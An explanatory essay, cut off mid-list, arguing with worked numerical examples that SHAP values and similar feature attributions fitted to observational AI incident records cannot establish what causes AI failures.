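# Why feature attributions on observational incident data cannot identify causes of AI failure

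## Incident records, feature attributions and the question of cause

An incident record is a report of a harm or near harm involving an AI system, stored with descriptive fields such as the sector, the developer, the conditions at the time and the severity of the harm. Public databases now hold thousands of these records. A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a model's prediction. A popular kind is the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) value, which averages an input's contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. An analyst could try to learn from AI failures by training a model on incident records to predict severity from the other fields, ranking those fields by SHAP value, and recommending action on the highest-ranked ones.

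Feature attributions computed from incident records cannot identify the causes of AI failure. Incident records are observational data, meaning that nobody assigned the conditions the analyst compares, so the cases may differ in other ways too. A high SHAP value shows that the model used a field, but it does not show that changing the field would have prevented any harm.

Some published studies follow this pattern or come close to it. *RaX-Crash* (2025), a study of injuries in city traffic, ranks crash features by their average absolute SHAP values and summarises the top ones for policy. One of the models it explains identified fewer than 8% of the fatal crashes, so the ranking is a weak guide even for predicting deaths. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) takes a similar approach to crashes of automated vehicles. Posted speed limit contributes most to its predictions of the worst injuries,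 while the immediate circumstances of the collision contribute most to its predictions of the milder classes. The study uses this difference to advise what safety evaluations should emphasise.

The same unsupported inference can be made without SHAP. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) sorted 3,494 records into themes by analysing their text, and took the concentration of incidents in a few themes as support for specific rules, including simulation testing for autonomous vehicles and mandatory audit trails for hiring algorithms. A cluster of news stories about hiring algorithms is not evidence that audit trails would have prevented the incidents, though the rules may still be good ones.

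In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues recommend SHAP for explaining what a model does and for diagnosing problems with it. They warn against the tempting assumption that the same tools show decision makers which features to manipulate. Scott Lundberg, who helped to invent SHAP, is a co-author.

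### What the records hold, and who fills them in

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors sort them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) list the database's own fields as an identifier, a title, a description, a date, and the alleged deployer, developer and harmed parties. They found no field for severity or cause. The editors have reason to be wary of both, since uncertainty about cause, severity and extent of harm is unavoidable in this kind of reporting, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

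An analyst who wants to predict severity from AIID reports has to get the severity ratings from another source. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* provides them, using a language model that reads the reports and rates ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. The ratings follow the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The model also records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional and whether it arose before or after deployment, and the Initiative publishes a list of possible causes that the model picked out for each incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses an export of 1,498 incidents with 30 severity ratings each, because the tracker rates every kind of harm separately as direct, indirect and inferred.

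Mylius (2025), who built the tool, estimated from spot checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, which is a large difference on a five-point scale. Humans do not agree much either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least that well. This is encouraging about the models but less encouraging about severity as a prediction target, though ten incidents is a very small sample.

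If one language model fills in both the suspected cause and the severity from the same news report, the two columns can agree because of how the model reads news reports. To reduce this risk, Mylius's tool rates severity in a separate step that receives only a structured list of harms, without the commentary in the original articles. But the first step both writes that list and assigns the causal labels.

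The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates more of the process. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models identify which news events are incidents (actual harm) or hazards (potential harm), and another model then records the severity, harm type and affected parties from three news articles per event. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

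In the United States, by contrast, companies fill in the official crash reports on automated vehicles themselves, under an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency adds five administrative fields and, apart from redactions, publishes the rest as the companies submitted it, verified or not. The column that a severity model would try to predict is called "Highest Injury Severity Alleged" in NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*. The agency added "Alleged" in 2023.

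In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand, assigning each one the technical or user issue that contributed most directly to the harm. Where a report did not establish that harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as mistaken and the user as badly harmed. This rule is defensible for a survey of risks, but a model trained on the resulting table would partly learn the coders' rule. The table's "cause" column would also contain the coders' own causal judgements, made before any statistical analysis.

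### Three questions inside "what drives harm?"

Suppose the fields were all accurate. An analyst who asks what drives harm could still mean any of three things:

1. Which fields predict severity among the records?
2. Which fields does this particular fitted model rely on?
3. What would change if someone intervened?

A feature can predict severity even if a model does not rely on it. If each developer in a database sells a single product, for example, the developer's name and the product's name carry the same information about severity. One model may use the developer's name and ignore the product's, while another does the reverse with equal accuracy. Their SHAP rankings will differ even though the records are the same.

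A feature can influence a model and help predict incidents even if changing it would not prevent them. In a master's dissertation, *Exploratory Analysis of Cyberattack Patterns on E-commerce Platforms Using Statistical Methods*, Adeniya (2025) trained four models on public breach records to identify high-risk periods, then computed SHAP values. The most influential feature in all four was the length of the written summary. This describes what the models relied on, and summary length is plausibly predictive, since serious breaches probably attract longer write-ups. But somebody writes the summary after the breach, so a company that shortened its summaries would suffer the same attacks. Year and quarter ranked next, and nobody can intervene on those. Adeniya claims only a correlation for summary length, and warns elsewhere that text length can bias later models.

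Nobody would mistake summary length for a cause of failure, but "human oversight present" or "posted speed limit" in the same position on the same chart would look like a finding. The opposite error can also occur. *CAS* (2026), which proposes an attribution score for interventions, points out that an intervention can have a real effect while its feature gets little predictive importance.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

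We can state the intervention question precisely with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Three small patterns in these graphs account for much of the trouble with incident data.

A **confounder** is a common cause of the suspected cause and the outcome. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort incoming patients, and clinicians review some of its decisions. Staff request review mostly for very sick patients, who also come to more harm whatever anyone does. Severe illness makes both review and harm more likely, so the two will tend to appear together even if review has no effect or reduces harm.

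A **mediator** is a step between cause and outcome. For example, a company gives a coding agent permission to write to its live database, the agent deletes records, and customers lose data. The deletion is the mediator between the permission and the loss. If the incident table has a column for the number of records deleted, a model can predict the loss from that column, and the permission column adds little to the prediction. The permission may then end up near the bottom when features are ranked by attribution, even though withdrawing it would have prevented both the deletion and the loss.

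A **collider** is a variable affected by two others. Looking only at some of its values can create an association between those two. Suppose a chatbot company reviews every conversation that did serious harm or involved a newly released version of the model, and no others. Across all conversations, the new version is as safe as the old one, but it looks much safer in the review file because conversations with the old version are included only if they did serious harm. Selection into a public incident database can create associations in the same way, and so can the choice of which columns to give a model. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), carbohydrate intake by itself gives a model no information about the target, but gains importance once the model also has a glucose reading.

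An analyst should adjust for the confounder, leave the mediator unadjusted when estimating the total effect, and avoid selecting on the collider. A standard SHAP ranking treats all three alike, as input features. The analyst generally can't infer the direction of causation from the data alone, since "A causes B" and "B causes A" can produce identical data. Determining the direction requires knowledge of how the hospital or the company works.

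The causal effect of a condition is how an outcome would change if the condition were set to one value instead of another, while everything the condition does not affect stayed the same. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case. The hospital example shows how much these two probabilities can differ. The figures below are invented and describe a complete log of decisions, including harmless ones.

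| Patients | Share of all patients | Share reviewed | Severe harm if reviewed | Severe harm if not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sick | 50% | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| Less sick | 50% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Review halves the risk in both groups. But nine in ten reviewed patients are very sick, so severe harm follows 18.2% of reviewed decisions (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%) and only 7.6% of the others (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4%). A model without the sickness column would learn that review predicts harm, and would be right. To find the effect of review, the analyst weights the two groups by their share of all patients:

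P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z of the confounder Z

This gives a severe harm rate of 11% if everyone gets a review and 22% if no one does. If the hospital abolished review because it ranked high among the predictors of harm, severe harm would rise well above its present level.

Without the sickness column, the log gives only two rates of severe harm, 18.2% with review and 7.6% without. A second hospital, where both groups of patients are equally sick and hurried reviewers overrule correct decisions, could produce the same rates. Review adds 10.6 percentage points of severe harm in that hospital but removes 11 in the first. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two hospitals, because both would keep producing the same log. A causal effect is identified when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it, and here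 they allow at least two, with opposite signs.

Restoring the column helps only if certain assumptions hold, and *CAS* lists the standard ones. In the hospital, "review" must mean something definite, and a review that someone orders must work like the reviews already in the log. Among equally sick patients, those who got a review must be comparable to those who did not, and each level of sickness must include some of both. Reviewing one patient must also not affect another, which could fail if the clinicians run short of time. The log alone is not enough to confirm all of these assumptions.

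Adding a do-operator to SHAP does not automatically make it identify the causes of harm. *Null importance* (2026) gives the quantity behind causal Shapley values as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the average prediction of the fitted model f when someone sets a chosen group of features S to the values x_S. This quantity describes how the intervention changes the model's predictions, while a safety team wants to know how it changes Y, the harm itself.

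### What incident records can still do

Incident records alone do not establish what causes AI failures, though they sometimes can when combined with defensible assumptions, comparison data or experiments.

Incident records on their own can still document that a kind of harm happens and suggest where to look for causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) builds on the second use with a framework that generates hypotheses about why an agent failed, then links each possible factor to the information an investigator would need to test it.

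Incident counts alone can suggest the wrong trend, which outside data can correct. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Matching incidents in the databases rose between 2024 and 2025. The researchers estimated from usage figures and OpenAI's published statistics that conversations with a harmful response also rose, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but that conversations in which such a response could occur rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share of these conversations with a harmful response therefore fell. The researchers rate their estimates as medium confidence, and the estimates do not show what brought the rate down.

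An analyst can also use SHAP values to detect when the model relies on a by-product of the reporting. If summary length is at the top of the chart, for example, the analyst can remove that column.

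## What a SHAP value measures

A SHAP value is the part of the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction that is assigned to one feature. Suppose a model trained on incident records predicts a 20% chance of severe harm for a particular case, and its average prediction over all cases is 13%. The SHAP values of that case's features add up to the difference, 7 percentage points, and some can be positive and others negative. The rule for dividing the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

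### The Shapley formula

For a model f with n features, the Shapley value of feature i in one case is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i

Here v(S) is the model's average prediction when we know only the features in S. If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction over all cases, and if S contains every feature, it is the actual prediction. The second bracket is therefore the change in the average prediction when we already know the features in S and then learn feature i.

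That change depends on what the person knew before, so the formula averages over the possibilities, using the first bracket as a weight. Shuffle the features into a random order, and the weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orders altogether. For a model with two features this comes to

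φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. A table with 20 features has more than half a million sets for each feature, so the software usually approximates the SHAP values.

Analysts typically rank features by averaging their absolute SHAP values over all cases, as *RaX-Crash* did. This removes the sign, so a feature that lowers predicted harm can rank as high as one that raises it.

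SHAP values divide up the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is accurate. The harm itself shaped the model during training but does not appear in the formula.

### Two ways to hide a feature

The formula leaves v(S) partly open. A model needs an entry in every column, so the analyst has to fill in the features outside S somehow. There are two common choices:

- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Fill the hidden columns with entries from randomly drawn records, whatever the known features are.
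- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]. Draw only from records that match the known features.

The marginal version often goes by the name "interventional", which has caused a good deal of confusion.

For example, suppose x1 = 1 means that a coding agent had write access to a live database, and x2 = 1 means that its operator had switched on detailed logging. Each variable is 1 in half the cases, and they are equal in 90% of cases. The model is f = x1, so it predicts severe loss whenever the agent had write access, regardless of logging. Take a case with both write access and logging.

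| What we know | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Write access | 1 | 1 |
| Logging | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. If we know only that logging was on, the marginal version draws write access at random and gives 0.5. The conditional version uses only cases with logging, 90% of which had write access, and gives 0.9.

In the marginal version, write access gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and logging gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. In the conditional version, write access gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3, and logging gets ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2. So logging receives two fifths of the credit for a prediction it did not affect. An analyst who read the chart causally might advise operators to turn logging off.

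### The dispute over the right version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal version in the first place. Its main example is the one above in which the two features always agree, and the conditional version gives the ignored feature 0.25, the same as the feature that the model uses.

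Their argument is that a model's inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, we should set it and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise have been, which means drawing them from their usual distribution without matching. This gives the marginal version:

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Other researchers had begun estimating the conditional version of SHAP more accurately, which they saw as an improvement. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop this work, and they note that SHAP's own tool for tree models has since switched to the marginal version.

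They also ran experiments on linear models, first with simulated data and then with smartphone measurements of human activity, and the marginal values came closer to the correct attributions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what the marginal version gives for a linear model. The experiments measure how far the conditional version departs from that standard, but they don't test whether the standard is right.

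There are also reasonable arguments for the conditional version. The marginal version evaluates the model on combinations that rarely or never occur. Only a tenth of the cases with write access lack logging, but the marginal version fills in "no logging" half the time. This is harmless when f = x1, but a model trained on real records may behave strangely on combinations absent from those records. The conditional version is also more stable when two columns always agree, like the developer and product names in the previous section. It divides the credit equally between them, while the marginal version gives all of it to whichever column the training procedure happened to pick. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that ranking such collinear pairs amounts to a coin flip, and proposes averaging SHAP values over many trained models.

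The marginal version describes which inputs the model uses, while the conditional version describes which columns carry information about its predictions. Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument when the goal is to debug a model. Settling the dispute would not help much in finding the causes of harm, because the intervention in "interventional" SHAP changes the model's inputs, not the world.

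In the hospital example from the previous section, a model with review as its only column predicts 18.2% for reviewed decisions and 12.9% on average, so "reviewed" has a SHAP value of +5.3 percentage points in both versions. Changing the entry from "no" to "yes" raises the prediction, but sending the patient for review halves the risk. Janzing and colleagues make this distinction by using separate symbols for an object's true features and the inputs that somebody plugs into the algorithm, and they state that their argument concerns only the inputs.

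### What the values leave open about the model

SHAP cannot answer even some questions about the model itself. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues study attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Conditional SHAP is not linear when features are dependent. In the example above, it gave logging an attribution of 0.2 although the model does not use logging.

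The theorem applies to moderately rich classes of models, a requirement neural networks easily meet. For such models, complete and linear attributions can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This includes inferring whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower the prediction, which change would get a person a better decision, and whether the model depends on a spurious feature.

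In a model with a single feature, that feature's SHAP value is the prediction f(x) minus the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts crash severity from speed alone, and a speed of 50 km/h has a SHAP value of +10 points. The prediction at 50 km/h is then 10 points above average, but predicted severity could be either rising or falling with speed at that point, because a rising curve and a falling one can have the same height at 50 km/h and the same average.

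This worst-case result shows that the methods can fail on some models in a rich class, but not that they fail on every model or how often they fail in practice. It doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributing predictions to groups of features, criticizes the theorem for assuming complicated functions and offering no clear way forward. The paper's own impossibility result needs only a very simple function and one group of correlated features. The criticism that the theorem offers no way forward is a little unfair, because Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, you can get the prediction at 55 km/h by entering that speed.

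The theorem is about the model, not about causes in the world, but it makes a causal reading harder to defend. An analyst who can't tell from a SHAP value whether changing a feature would raise or lower the model's output has little basis for saying how the change would affect harm.

### Colliders among the columns

A good model will sometimes use a column that is unrelated to the outcome. Martin and Haufe give an example in *cc-Shapley*, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and breakfast raise the reading:

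glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Glucose is a collider here because diabetes and carbohydrate intake both raise it. One breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes, but once the glucose reading is known, it greatly changes the estimated chance of diabetes. Under these equations, a patient with a reading of 125 who ate 20 units of carbohydrate has about a 96% chance of having diabetes. A patient with the same reading who ate 60 units has a chance below 5%, since breakfast explains the high reading. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values, and a careless reader would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

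Statisticians call a column like carbohydrate a suppressor, because a model can use it to remove noise from another column. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best possible model must do this, so improving the model won't fix the problem. Switching to the marginal version won't either, because the fitted model lowers its prediction as carbohydrate rises, and the marginal version accurately reflects that.

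The same thing could easily happen with incident records. Suppose a table includes the number of news articles about each incident and whether the developer is famous. Severe harm and fame both attract articles. Among incidents with fifty articles, those involving famous developers will tend to be milder, because fame explains part of the coverage. In a model that predicts severity from both columns, "famous developer" would then have negative SHAP values, even if famous developers were no safer than others.

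One could avoid this by examining each feature alone. Martin and Haufe reject that because some features matter only in combination. (Their printed example, the product of two coin flips, doesn't quite work if the flips are 0 or 1, since each is then informative by itself. An outcome that occurs when exactly one of the two flips is heads would make their point.) They keep the other features as context but change how the context enters. The ordinary Shapley value, in the form they use, adds up terms like E[Y | X_j, S] − E[Y | S], where Y is the outcome itself. They replace these with

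E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Suppose we still observe the feature of interest, X_j, but now set the context features S by hand. If we set the glucose reading to 125, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then doesn't help predict diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a value of exactly zero. Its usefulness for interpreting the reading is credited to glucose instead. With this method, the values generally no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

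To test the correction, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems and compared one feature's regression coefficient with and without a second feature as context. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its stand-alone value, but setting it by intervention did not. In a simulation where a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values gave a high index a negative relevance because two blood-sugar measurements in the data were colliders, while the corrected values gave it a positive relevance.

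They also used real protein measurements from cells, for which biologists have published a causal graph. One protein, considered by itself, had a slightly positive relevance to another. Ordinary Shapley values made that relevance mixed or even negative, while the corrected values kept it positive. I would put less weight on this test because the researchers calculated both sets of values on data generated from a model fitted to the published graph, and nobody knows the right attributions.

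The correction requires the causal graph, which the data may not supply, and the assumption that the graph leaves out no common causes. In the linear simulations, an algorithm recovered the graph from the data, but it relied on linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise, which are unlikely in an incident table full of categorical variables. The correction also requires two new models for every combination of feature and context, so it scales badly.

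Even with the right graph, a cc-Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing the feature. In Martin and Haufe's example, glucose keeps its high cc-Shapley value, although lowering the glucose reading would not cure diabetes. They deliberately chose not to intervene on every feature. Doing so would have made all the values zero, because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in the example.

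### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* compares two older methods that use a causal graph to divide the credit differently. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in 2020, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a cause at the start of a chain gets the credit for what follows from it. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed the same year, keep all the orders but define v(S) as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Unlike the marginal version, this definition intervenes on the real features, so setting one feature also changes the features it causes before they reach the model.

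The logging example shows how much the credit depends on the graph. Operators might get write access only after they switch on logging, or they might switch on logging because the agent has write access. Or a premium subscription, which the table does not record, might tend to come with both. Each cell lists the credit for write access first and for logging second.

| Method | Logging leads to write access | Write access leads to logging | Subscription leads to both |
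|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Causal | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |

The records and the model are identical in all three columns, so the analyst cannot use them to choose between the columns. These methods do not discover the graph, so the analyst has to supply it. If the analyst is unsure which graph is right, they can at least repeat the calculation for each plausible one. Bucur mentions a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions that considered three graphs.

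These methods also give credit to indirect influences. If logging leads to write access, logging affects the prediction through write access, and the marginal version misses this. But if the model is wrong about what write access does, a correct graph of the features will not fix that error.

### When a fitted model does show a causal effect

Under some conditions, a fitted model can correctly be read causally. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the partial dependence plot, a standard chart of how a model's predictions vary with one feature. To draw it, the analyst sets that feature to the same value in every record, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. This is the adjustment formula that gave the effect of review in the hospital, with the model's prediction in place of the observed rate of harm. The marginal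 version of SHAP also uses partial dependence for v({i}), so the result is directly relevant to SHAP.

For the plot to show the causal effect of a feature on the outcome, the other features in the model must satisfy Pearl's back-door condition, which has two parts:

1. None of them is an effect of the suspected cause, even indirectly.
2. Together they block every back-door path, meaning every chain of arrows between the suspected cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause.

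A back-door path usually runs through a common cause, and including that cause in the model blocks the path. A path through a collider is already blocked, but including the collider can open it.

In the hospital, sickness satisfies both parts because it comes before review and is the only common cause of review and harm. When the model has columns for both sickness and review, its partial dependence is 11% with review and 22% without, and the difference of −11 percentage points is the true effect. The marginal SHAP value of review is about −6 points for a very sick patient who got one. If we calculate this value for every patient twice, with the review entry set to "yes" and then to "no", the difference averages −11 points, which is again the true effect.

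The conditional version gives review +1.7 points for the same very sick patient, even though review cut that patient's risk from 40% to 20%. Half of the conditional value comes from comparing all reviewed patients with the average, and the reviewed patients are mostly very sick. The cc-Shapley value is also +1.7, because the method removes collider bias but not confounding. So the choice of version can reverse the value's sign, even with the right columns and a perfect model.

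This is a serious reply to the claim that SHAP values never have a causal meaning. But it relies on what we know about the hospital, and Zhao and Hastie are cautious about their own examples. They studied air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston, assuming that pollution did not cause any of the other recorded features. Their plots were mostly flat until pollution reached a high level, where prices dropped. They left open whether pollution caused the drop or remaining confounding explained it. They require both a causal diagram and a model that predicts well, and *RaX-Crash* did not have such a model for fatal crashes.

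Incident records will often fail the first part of the condition because many of their fields describe what happened after the suspected cause, such as the type of harm or the number of people affected. Some of these fields are mediators, like the number of deleted records in the earlier database example. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the model's output. A natural direct effect is the effect of changing one feature while all the others keep their recorded values, so the plot leaves out harm that passes through a mediator. The analyst has to remove the fields that describe later events, even though they may well be the best predictors.

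The second part requires the table to contain the reasons some deployments had the suspected cause and others did not. A company might add human oversight because the task is dangerous, or release a product first to its most experienced customers. The AI Incident Database has no fields for reasons like these. The records must also represent the cases the causal claim is about, and a collection of only reported harms may not.

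Interpreting a ranking causally requires still more, because it involves a causal claim about every feature at once. In the database example, an analyst estimating the effect of deletions should include write access, because it causes the deletions and may also cause other losses. An analyst estimating the total effect of write access should leave deletions out, so the two estimates need different models. One model can satisfy the back-door condition for every feature in the ranking only if no feature causes any other, and it is hard to think of an incident table where that is true.

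### The simulation by SHAP's developers

SHAP's documentation illustrates its warning against causal readings with a simulation. Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of every feature on renewals. They trained a model on eight features and computed SHAP values. The three features with the largest values were the discount offered, advertising spend and the number of bugs the customer reported, and a causal reading would have been wrong about all three.

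| Feature | What the SHAP values suggest | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lowers it | Raises it slightly |
| Advertising spend | Raises it | None |
| Bugs reported | Raises it | None |
| State of the economy | Raises it | Raises it |

Advertising spend is the most instructive error. The company spent more on customers who used the product heavily or had a recent upgrade, and both of those features were in the model. But the training procedure favoured simple models, and advertising spend summarised several real causes in one column, so the model relied on it. This shows that SHAP can attribute predictions to the wrong feature even when the model predicts well and includes the right ones.

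The researchers fixed this with double machine learning. They predicted advertising spend from its possible causes, predicted renewal from the same features, and checked whether the unexplained part of spending was related to the unexplained part of renewal. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). This worked because they specified which features to treat as possible common causes, and that knowledge again came from outside the data.

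The SHAP values for the economy matched its causal effect because the economy was independent of the other features and of anything unrecorded. Dillon and colleagues consider such independence uncommon in real data unless the data include experiments. They built the simulation to illustrate these errors, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are in practice.

The SHAP values for discounts and bug reports were misleading for a different reason. Customers who needed the product more were more likely to renew and to report bugs, and the sales team offered them smaller discounts. The data did not include need, so the analysts could not adjust for it as they had for the causes of advertising spend.

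## How an unrecorded common cause misleads the attributions

The hospital log could not show whether review helped or harmed because it had no column for how sick each patient was. Many incident tables lack such a column, and no calculation on the remaining columns can recover the missing information.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a company runs AI agents on many tasks and logs every task, including the ones that went well, so there is no selective reporting. The log has two columns. R is 1 if a human reviewed the agent's plan before the agent acted, and Y is 1 if the task ended in severe harm. The figures are again invented.

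In World A, half the tasks are hazardous (U = 1), but the log has no column for U. Staff request a review for 80% of the hazardous tasks and 20% of the others, so half of all tasks get one. Out of every 1,000 tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Severe harms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, reviewed | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Hazardous, not reviewed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Other, reviewed | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Other, not reviewed | 400 | 60 | 15% |

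Review lowers the risk in both kinds of task, but the log mixes the two kinds together. Of the reviewed tasks, 80% are hazardous. Of the others, only 20% are. The log therefore gives these rates of severe harm:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

P(Y = 1 | R = 0) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24

If the company reviewed every task, half of the reviewed tasks would be hazardous, because ordering a review does not change the task. The same goes for abolishing review. So the weights become 0.5 and 0.5:

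P(Y = 1 | do(R = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

P(Y = 1 | do(R = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375

Imposing review everywhere would give a severe harm rate of 22.5%, against 37.5% with no review at all.

World B has no U. Staff choose a random half of the tasks for review, and review itself makes severe harm more likely, perhaps because operators watch the agent less closely once somebody has approved its plan. Severe harm follows 33% of reviewed tasks and 24% of the others. Nothing affects both review and harm, so these are also the rates the company would see if it reviewed every task or none.

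In both worlds, a log that records only whether each task was reviewed and whether severe harm occurred will show, on average per 1,000 tasks, 165 reviewed tasks with severe harm, 335 reviewed tasks without it, 120 unreviewed tasks with it and 380 unreviewed tasks without it.

Now train a perfect model on the log. It predicts 0.33 for a reviewed task and 0.24 for an unreviewed one, and its average prediction is 0.285. With a single feature, both versions of SHAP give the prediction minus the average:

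- Reviewed: 0.33 − 0.285 = +0.045
- Not reviewed: 0.24 − 0.285 = −0.045

These values are the same in both worlds. Reading them causally would give the correct direction of the effect in World B, but in World A it would lead the company to abolish a safeguard that prevents 15 severe harms per 100 tasks.

The same argument applies to any other calculation on the log, including any new attribution method. The result depends only on the records, and the records follow the same probabilities in both worlds. If a method has a 70% chance of indicating that review reduces harm in World A, it has the same chance of indicating this in World B, where it is wrong. No method can do better than a coin toss in both worlds. More records would only make the estimates of the 33% and 24% more precise, and no model could be more accurate because this one is already perfect.

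Some attribution methods are defined so that their values differ between the two worlds. Do-Shapley values, which *cc-Shapley* distinguishes from the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, use the outcome itself in place of the fitted model. For a reviewed task, they are 0.225 − 0.285 = −0.06 in World A and +0.045 in World B. But calculating them requires P(Y = 1 | do(R = 1)), which the log does not determine.

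The log does limit how large the effect of review could be. If the company reviewed every task, the severe harm in tasks that already get a review would still affect 16.5% of all tasks. The other half of the tasks could add between 0 and 50 percentage points, so the total would be between 16.5% and 66.5%. The same reasoning gives 12% to 62% if the company reviewed none. The effect of review is therefore between −45.5 and +54.5 percentage points. A range calculated this way includes zero for any yes-or-no cause and outcome.

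An analyst who knows that staff send dangerous tasks for review has good reason to favour World A, but that knowledge comes from the staff and could not have come from the log.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

One could suspect that these two worlds are a freak case. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that the problem is general. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of questions into three layers:

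1. **Association:** How often do reviewed tasks end in severe harm?
2. **Intervention:** How often would tasks end in severe harm if the company reviewed them all?
3. **Counterfactual:** Would this particular task, which nobody reviewed and which ended badly, have ended well with a review?

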